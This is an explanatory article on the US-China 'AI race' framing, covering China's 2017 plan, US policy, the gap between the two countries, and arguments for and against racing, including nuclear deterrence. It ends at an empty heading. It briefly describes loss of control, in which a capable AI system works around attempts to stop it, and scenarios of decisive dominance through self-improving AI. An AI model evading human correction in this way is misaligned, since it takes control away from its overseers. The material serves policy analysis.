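# The US-China AI race framing and the argument that rapid deployment harms all parties

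## How AI came to be described as a race between the United States and China

The term "AI race" describes the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between countries, chiefly the United States and China, in which being first matters most. American politicians of both parties use this description, and it has been the leading theme of US federal AI policy since 2025. In 2017, Chinese leaders set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Critics in both countries think the race description is misleading. They argue that a country that rushes dangerous AI systems into use harms itself as well as its rival and everyone else, so it can deploy them first and still end up worse off. Whether officials accept the race description affects how much testing they ask of AI companies and whether they think talks with the other country are worthwhile.

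### Frames

A frame is a way of describing a situation that makes some facts prominent and suggests a response to them. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation gives the same information as one who says that 10 die, but the patient may well decide differently.

In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to cancel his predecessor's AI rules, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which argues against the race story. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) took the four-month gap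 as a sign that AI knowledge leaks quickly, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up the follower too.

### The terms of the dispute

Talk of a race tends to encourage zero-sum thinking, because a race has one winner. A situation is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in poker, where every dollar one player wins is a dollar another player loses. In a positive-sum situation, the gains outweigh the losses and everyone can come out ahead, as when neighbours swap spare tomatoes for spare eggs. In other situations, everyone can lose. If two drivers speed towards the last parking space and collide, both are worse off, regardless of who was ahead.

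Critics of the race make a shared-cost argument that hasty deployment of dangerous AI imposes costs on all parties, including the country that deploys first. Deployment here means putting an AI system to use, whether by public release or inside the developer's own organisation or a government. The costs to others resemble what economists call externalities, which fall on people who had no part in the decision.

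In international relations, a security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, leaving both less secure. Arbel and Tokson suspect that describing AI development as a race can create a security dilemma where none existed, because each country then reads the other's spending as proof of hostile intent.

Much of the argument concerns AI that, on most accounts, does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An employer could assign it both bookkeeping and contract drafting, and have no reason to prefer a good human employee for either. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Modern chess programs already have a similar advantage over club players, and superintelligence would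 have it in science, business and military planning as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The paper also notes that the timing is uncertain. Experts who answered a 2023 survey gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived.

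Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. A driver whose accelerator jams as the brakes fail faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, but a capable AI system can also work around attempts to stop it.

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Governments limit these sales because of what buyers could make with the goods. The chips matter because developers need very large numbers of them to train leading AI models.

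### China's 2017 plan and the reaction to it

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by a group of China specialists, the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage" in it. The plan has three steps:

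- By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan.
- By 2025 it was to lead the world in some technologies and applications, with a core industry of more than 400 billion yuan.
- By 2030 it was to reach a world-leading level in theory, technology and applications and become "the world's primary AI innovation center". The core industry was by then to exceed 1 trillion yuan, and related industries 10 trillion.

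The State Council justified this partly by arguing that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for national competitiveness and security, so China had to take the initiative as well. It acknowledged that China was behind, listing high-end chips, basic theory and core algorithms among the things the country lacked.

Much of the State Council's document concerns other matters. The council wanted AI to revive slowing growth and to help with medical care and pensions in an ageing society. It called for open-source sharing and for China to help manage AI globally and contribute to its development worldwide. It also wanted military and civilian researchers to exchange their results. It warned of lost jobs and invaded privacy, asked officials to minimise risk, and scheduled the first AI laws and safety assessments for 2025. The document can be read both as a challenge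 to American primacy and as the industrial policy of a middle-income country with too few young workers.

Readers abroad focused mostly on the 2030 date. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the goal "attention-grabbing" but noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before their government set any targets. In Washington, people soon drew comparisons with the Cold War. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS likened the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, and Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to this reaction. By 2018 technology executives were citing Chinese competitors when they argued against regulation. Official wording was still milder. The order Trump signed in February 2019, still listed on the White House's *AI Action Plan* web page, was titled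 "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

### From competition to race in Washington

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to work out what AI meant for national security. The commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021, and the think tank CNAS welcomed it the same day in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The commission's leaders judged China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. "We must win the AI competition", they wrote in the NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, referring to the part of the competition that was sharpening the rivalry with China. In the same passage, they used the verb "race" for cooperation, writing that the United States should race together with partners towards discoveries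 that benefit humanity, such as vaccines.

NSCAI's *The Final Report* called for the foundations of widespread AI use across the Department of Defense by 2025 and a US lead of at least two generations in chips. It also called for federal research funding outside defence to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, as Defense One (2021) reported. But it said the United States could compete with China without ending joint AI research or cutting off all technology trade, a line that Klein highlighted in the *South China Morning Post*. One chapter covered the testing that would justify trust in AI systems, and another urged steps with both competitors and allies to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons.

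The Biden administration took up the more restrictive part of this advice, and in October 2022 it imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China. Transformer attributes the policy partly to the belief, which had spread among officials, that AGI would come soon and suddenly and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If that is right, coming second is hardly better than coming last, and "race" is a fairly literal description.

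In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission officially recommended that the United States race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which gives orders for them priority over others.

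All 12 commissioners, appointed from both parties, voted for the report as a whole. They judged the United States to be ahead in most of the ingredients of AI, though they thought China was advancing fast and had found some ways around the export controls. Their definition of AGI begins with systems as good as humans in all cognitive domains but ends with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence. Congress would in effect have been racing towards superintelligence, a harder and more dangerous goal, while calling it AGI. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners that February and found a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, at a time when neither the new administration nor Congress planned much regulation of AI.

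After returning to office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025) on 23 January 2025, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, so that they could suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. It also required them to write an action plan within 180 days. The order does not contain the words "race" or "China".

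The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, is headed "Winning the Race", and its first sentence says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three senior officials, including Sacks, signed the introduction. They recalled the space race as one that America had won, and described the January order as a call to keep dominance "in this global race", a phrase that does not appear in the order. The goal had also changed since 2024, when the commissioners wanted the United States to reach AGI first. The White House now wanted the country to have the largest AI "ecosystem", on the grounds that whoever had the largest one would set the world's AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

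The plan's recommendations cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and the first is to remove regulation that slows AI companies down. The plan also recommends safety measures, including research into controlling AI systems, better evaluation methods, and biosecurity. Its introduction mentions competitors without naming China, but later proposals seek to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. On the day of the plan's release, Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised it as a policy for American supremacy "in the race with China". Outside observers interviewed by The Hill that month generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. Academic critics had already questioned the race framing. *Yellow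 Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article in *Big Data & Society*, argues that talk of an AI arms race draws on much older Western fears of domination by China.

### Official language in Beijing

The State Council's 2017 plan described a competition in which China sought a first-mover advantage and the "commanding heights" of AI. That makes it hard to maintain that Beijing spoke only of cooperation while Washington spoke of victory. But the plan set a target date and a target for industrial turnover, and described no single breakthrough that would decide the competition.

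Later Chinese documents focus more on using AI than on leading in it, according to Transformer. The AI+ Initiative, a national blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies whose benefits spread widely regardless of who had them first. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI but promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Such statements do not show whether China acts accordingly.

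Chinese scholars have rejected the race metaphor. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that it presents AI as zero-sum, although supply chains, researchers and open-source software still cross borders. Xiao also argues that the metaphor makes speed the priority and leads each government to see the other's precautions as strategic moves. Xiao writes as a scholar, and the essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything. It asks the two countries to keep the management of shared risks separate from their competition over capabilities, not to stop competing.

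### The two claims

Those who accept the race framing claim that advanced AI will bring military and economic advantages so large that the leading country will set the terms for the rest. They conclude that the United States must move faster than China and accept some risk, because coming second would be more dangerous.

Critics of the race framing claim that deploying powerful AI hastily can harm the winner, the loser and third countries alike, at worst through war or loss of control over the AI. A country that wins by rushing may therefore end up worse off than if both had moved more slowly.

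## What "race" means and whether the two countries are in one

How much a country should risk to come first depends on what it would win. Politicians who speak of the AI race may mean any of four contests: an arms race between militaries, a race to build the first superintelligence, commercial competition over new products, or a contest to adopt AI most widely. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another, and losing has very different consequences in each.

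Journalists have used the language of competition for many kinds of rivalry. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, published between 2012 and 2019, for passages that described AI development as a contest, including an "arms race", a "battle for talent" or a rivalry between companies. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. The talk of a race in these outlets therefore began before the plan.

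Most of the articles used the idea of competition to explain events. A growing share used it to argue for change or criticised the idea itself. The Americans who most often used it to argue for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. CSET called the findings provisional. The articles came from only three outlets and were all published well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

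| Contest | Prize | Finish line | Can both sides gain? | What the runner-up gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military arms race | An advantage in war, or in threatening it | None, since each side answers the other's weapons | Rarely; both may spend more and end up with the same balance | A weaker military until it catches up |
| First superintelligence | On the strongest accounts, lasting dominance | Possibly, if the leader can stop everyone else | Only if the leader keeps control of the system and shares the benefits | Submission to the leader, or the same disaster if nobody controls the system |
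| Commercial innovation | Sales and market share | None | Yes | A smaller share of the market, and ideas to copy |
| Adoption | Higher productivity and better services | None | Yes | Similar benefits later, and less relative power in the meantime |

### The military arms race

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tested the military meaning of "race" against a definition Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under that definition, two or more countries must raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than pressures at home. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25 percent.

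Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on strength and linked policies but failed the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Wallace's test, however, concerns the growth of spending, not its level. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which works out at about 31 percent a year. The two sets of figures hardly match, probably because it is hard to separate AI spending from ordinary software spending. But Wallace was concerned with the whole military budget, and an extra billion dollars barely changes a total of more than $700 billion. Scharre's conclusion holds for those years, mostly because military AI was still so small.

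Wallace's condition about causes is harder to check. It means that a build-up with mainly domestic causes is not an arms race. In a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), the war scholar Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as real needs abroad do. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects on more practical grounds that observers of earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles, but nobody agrees on what to count for AI, so a clever choice of statistics can support almost any story about who is ahead.

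Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better, since two militaries may each automate more of their operations just to keep pace with the other, without either gaining an advantage. He does not conclude that military AI is harmless.

### The contest for the first superintelligence

Of the four contests, only this one might have a finish line. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine holds that AI systems will at some point do most AI research, which will speed up progress and keep widening any gap between the leader and the rest. The leader will then use its advantage to develop weapons that could disarm every rival with little loss to itself. On this view, a country that automates AI research a few months late may never catch up.

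Supporters of the doctrine assume that the leader can control its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect nobody to control such a system, so it hardly matters who builds it first. Under a third view, the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but leaves the existing economic and military order in place. Its supporters can believe in commercial competition and a contest over adoption, but have no reason to expect anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

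Arbel and Tokson doubt that even superintelligence would end the race. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, so rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. To secure a lasting win, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. If they are right, a government that reached superintelligence first would still have to decide whether to attack. Arbel and Tokson think that officials who are considering any of these actions should say so openly.

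### Commercial innovation and adoption

The phrase "arms race" also suggests that states care only about security and do nothing but compete. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) take up this criticism from Peter Asaro's *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019) in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*. Their article summarises in German *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a study in which the Darmstadt research group PEASEC and two co-authors analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union.

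They propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" for a competition in which states seek technological leadership while their companies and researchers also cooperate across borders. Four features define it:

- The payoffs are uncertain. The strategy papers waver between zero-sum reasoning and the hope of mutual gain.
- Networks of companies, universities and government bodies compete, where an arms race would have single-minded states.
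- Governments pursue wealth and status as well as security.
- The meaning of AI stays open. A Chinese document mentions "killer bee" weapons, but the papers more often treat AI as a key technology for the whole economy.

The governments seldom wrote about AI as a superintelligence. This is useful evidence of what they wanted, but the strategy papers that the German summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before AGI became a common topic in Washington. PEASEC also reports that states rarely use opportunities for cooperation, so the label "innovation race" does not imply that relations are friendly.

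Companies can compete in this way indefinitely. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson doubt that any company can hold such a lead for long, because AI products have few network effects. Unlike telephones, they don't become much more useful as more people use them, and customers can switch to a cheaper or faster model. Arbel and Tokson concede there are good arguments on the other side, and some companies may yet find a way to keep their customers.

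Competitors can also benefit from each other's success. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that the American company Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, for customer service. Alibaba lets developers download many of its models for free, so Airbnb gets a capable model cheaply and Alibaba gains influence.

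Adoption is the most peaceful of the four contests, but it can still change the balance of power. Scharre's example is the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 6 percent in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. So a late adopter may gain in absolute terms and still lose much of its relative power. But the example gives little support to a sprint, because the advantage built up over decades and went to several countries at once, including Germany, which had not been first.

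The current American government seems to have this contest in mind, together with the commercial one. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. The choice of meaning affects policy. If the aim is for the world to use American technology, selling chips to Chinese companies can count as progress, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. In a race to superintelligence, the same sale helps China.

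### Drones, hospitals, chips and a first superintelligence

Autonomous drones come closest to an arms race. According to Arbel and Tokson, both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. No single drone ends the contest, and each side has to respond to the other's improvements. The side with the worse drones loses people and ground until it catches up. Both countries would be safer if neither fielded such weapons, but neither can easily stop alone. However, the batteries and sensors in military drones are also used in delivery drones, so a government that treats every advance in drone technology as a military threat will overestimate its rival.

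Hospital software is different. Suppose a Chinese hospital introduces a program that finds tumours earlier. No American patient is worse off, and American hospitals may later buy the program or develop something similar. Companies that sell such programs can take customers from each other, but patients in both countries gain. If the hospital introduces the program before anyone has tested it properly, its own patients bear the harm, so a rival's progress seems a poor reason to shorten the tests.

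Chip supply is the best example of a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly, but they accept that some of it leaks more slowly. Companies outside China have led for decades in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips. Their lead has lasted because it depends on factories, enormous investment and practical skills that nobody can copy from a paper. Because chips are scarce, one side can also deny them to the other. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian institute oiip, therefore treats control of the whole chain of resources behind AI, from chips upwards, as a central aim of states. It describes two contests with different rules and stakes instead of a single race.

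Yet chips also show that policy can make a contest more zero-sum. Before 2023 the American company Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, which suited both Nvidia and its customers. Chan reports that after the export controls, Chinese chips made up 41 percent of that market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Nvidia has lost sales and Chinese developers work with worse chips, while Chinese chipmakers have gained customers they might never have won otherwise. China does have a definite goal here, which is to make chips without foreign suppliers, and Chan compares that effort to the Manhattan Project. Its engineers have built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

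The first superintelligent system could matter in all four contests at once. Its owner could use it to design weapons, products and medicines, and perhaps a better version of the system itself. Whether the runner-up would then lose everything depends on how quickly the system could improve itself and whether anyone could control it, and nobody yet knows either. If improvement is slow, the runner-up builds a similar system some months later and the competition goes on. If it is fast and the leader stays in control, the runner-up may never catch up. If nobody stays in control, both countries face the same danger.

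### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Americans who argue for speed often assume that China has the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke disputed this in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods promising but probably inadequate. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and they saw no sign of a huge state project to build it. In their view, the race to AGI was among American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

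Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out the wider argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will eventually allow the leading actor to hold its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. But according to Transformer, he calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a fiction, and he fears that the story could bring about the race it describes.

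Chan, who testified more recently, in April 2026, agreed about the government's aims. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, science and public services, and do not have AGI as their goal. They especially emphasize robots and other machines that act in the physical world, where China's factories give it an advantage. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese AI companies concentrate on getting more out of each chip. Many of their models activate only part of the network for each piece of text, which saves computing power.

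Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a general AI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks a truly general system must be able to act in the physical world. The usual Chinese term for AGI, according to Transformer, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a tool with many uses than a finish line.

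This evidence does not show whether China has chosen not to race or is unable to. Chan argues both that Beijing has other priorities and that Chinese companies lack chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Unless chips became plentiful, outside observers would struggle to distinguish a government that does not want superintelligence from one that lacks the means to pursue it. If scarcity is the main reason, China's restraint may end when its chip factories catch up, and its behavior in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence of what it will do in 2030.

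Transformer's strongest evidence for choice is that the Chinese government has not pooled the country's scarce computing power. A government that wanted superintelligence above all and had too few chips would have good reason to do so. China might still pool its chips later or in secret, but a secret project of that size would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Alibaba. On 22 September 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that the Qwen team was working towards artificial superintelligence, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. Wu announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company's flagship has 2.4 trillion. He also presented a new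 chip, due for mass production in early 2027, and said Alibaba Cloud's data centres would exceed 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032.

Wu also claimed "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement, which the dominance doctrine depends on. Vietnam Investment Review's *Alibaba targets 10 trillion parameters with next-generation Qwen 4 model* (2026), which reproduces the company's press release, gives some details. In a month of fully automated runs, the flagship model went through 33 cycles of designing experiments, checking data and diagnosing errors. Its score on an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. In another experiment, the model spent more than 60 hours designing a chip component and reduced its area by 42 percent.

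The company made these claims itself, at an event for customers, and a five-point gain is far from runaway progress. The chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke at the same event about moving "from technological breakthroughs toward value creation", which is close to the government's emphasis. Wu's speech does not show that Beijing has adopted his goal.

Some Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI, which weakens the claim that only American companies are racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say a race is under way in the United States because its companies pursue AGI, even though the US government has no AGI project of its own. By that standard, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are racing too, since their chief executives have also said they want to build AGI. They have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, when Microsoft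 had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence with limited means, while their government mostly wants something else from AI.

### How far apart the two countries are

In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the best American ones. He based this on common tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. These tests don't measure a model's price or how many people use it, and they cannot cover unreleased systems.

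Two narrower estimates followed. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag of open models, which anyone can download, at about four months. This measures the gap between the countries only indirectly, because American companies also publish open models and some Chinese models are closed. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. A model's skill at breaking into computers is weak evidence of its skill at designing drugs or running a factory.

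A short lag also does not mean that China could soon take the lead, because it shows how fast Chinese companies can follow and may overstate how fast they would advance with nobody to follow. Chinese developers have published useful ideas of their own, but some have also relied on distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The American company Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress.

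Which country is ahead also depends on the measure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned early in 2026 to spend a combined $650 billion that year, more than any Chinese company could match. But developers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones, and researchers from China made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. Developers may not use the models they download for important work, though, and the researchers may later work in other countries.

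A lag of a few months matters little to a hospital or a factory, because installing new software and training the staff can easily take longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks such a lag could be decisive in a rapid "intelligence explosion".

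## The argument for getting ahead and the objections to it

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for racing in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument centers on an intelligence explosion, the self-accelerating AI research that the dominance doctrine predicts. He had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024, after he raised concerns about its security. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

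His argument comes down to four premises:

1. The first state with AGI or superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Its lead lasts long enough to use.
3. The rival will not stop if the leader does.
4. The rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of haste.

If all four are true, a government should put speed first.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. A country with superintelligence, he argues, would have billions of automated scientists and could make a century of military progress in under ten years. A lead of one to three years might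 then matter as much as the coalition's lead of decades. Rendall and colleagues quote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", Trump's version of the argument from September 2026.

Some people in the industry support the second premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic also told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Amadori and colleagues collected both statements.

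Vice President Vance has relied on the last two premises together. He warned that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the fourth premise's comparison explicitly when he ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its designers or users intend. Arbel and Tokson quote both men. Hegseth was speaking of military AI in general, and he gave no estimate of either risk in that sentence.

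Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came closest to stating the conclusion when he stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in an August 2026 essay. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a racing country in much the same way, as one that avoids anything that would slow its own work on advanced AI and tries to slow its competitors.

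### A lead as a way to afford caution

Aschenbrenner also argues that moving fast would make AI development safer. He expects serious trouble controlling superhuman systems, and thinks a country only two months ahead would have no margin for dealing with it, while a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead. It could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or give much of its computing power to alignment research. In his account, once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI.

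In the argument for getting ahead, haste is a way to gain time, whereas in the four-premise argument it is a danger that a country accepts. The time gained does no good unless somebody later uses it.

Suppose the leader believes it is six months ahead and stops for three months of safety work. If it is right, it still has a three-month lead when it finishes. If the lead is really two months, a less careful rival that does not stop catches up after two months and is a month ahead by the end of the pause. If the leader discovers its mistake after six weeks, it has about two weeks before the rival catches up, and it will be strongly tempted to abandon the safety work half done.

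Suppose the rival also stops for three months. The leader keeps its two-month lead, and both have done the tests. The time a leader can spend on safety without falling behind is therefore its lead plus the time its rival spends on safety, and the two countries could negotiate how long the rival spends.

The leader has less time to spend on safety if only a large lead is decisive. If a decisive lead is four months, a leader who is six months ahead can spend only two months on safety. The leader could well misjudge its lead by a few months, since published estimates of the current gap range from about four to seven months and mostly compare models already released.

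Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan for political reasons. It assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and that Washington could then make Beijing accept its terms without intolerable losses. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and wants to offer the deal partly to head off a last-ditch attack. Rendall and colleagues also point out that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. They add that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned, and a government that does not care about alignment will not use its lead to work on it. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have done better on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected.

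### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities, so neither can gain a decisive advantage without a way to avoid nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide one, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched.

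The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. He argues that nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war and a weaker country that cares more can outbid a stronger one. He argues that economic growth from AGI would not change this.

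To escape retaliation, the owner of an AGI would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed almost every enemy weapon. Such a strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost at once, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable (both numbers are illustrative), the chance of every step working would be about 37 percent, and few leaders would risk their cities on those odds.

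The threatened country could also make the task harder:

- It could add decoys, and choose missile paths at random so that no computer could predict them.
- It could cut its command systems off from outside networks and program missiles before launch, so that they needed no further contact.
- It could put submarines in large lakes, beyond the reach of an enemy's navy.
- It could hide small nuclear bombs in the enemy's country in advance. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get large volumes past determined border guards.

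Some of these measures are alarming in themselves, and Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new arms races and dangers. He also accepts that AGI could help a country take territory that its opponent does not regard as vital. For instance, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He makes an exception for an AGI that could control minds, and he offers no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals.

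Rendall and colleagues reply that a superintelligence may find methods nobody has thought of. People who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning, but it creates a problem for supporters of racing. Fearon argues that if AGI can do anything physics allows, no safeguards would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it, so racing to acquire it would make little sense.

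Others are less certain than either side. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Aschenbrenner could be right about deterrence but is unsure. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment say deterrence will probably hold.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Submarines and decoys take years to build, while Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. But the attacker needs factories too, and Fearon expects production and military training to lag well behind an AGI's ideas. Superhuman hacking could be faster because it needs few factories, and defence against it depends on how well a country has isolated its command systems beforehand. Fearon is more convincing about a lead of months, provided nuclear powers prepare in time, but his case is weaker for a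 lead of many years. Even if he is right, leaders who wrongly fear a disarming strike may still fire first in a crisis.

### How long a lead would last

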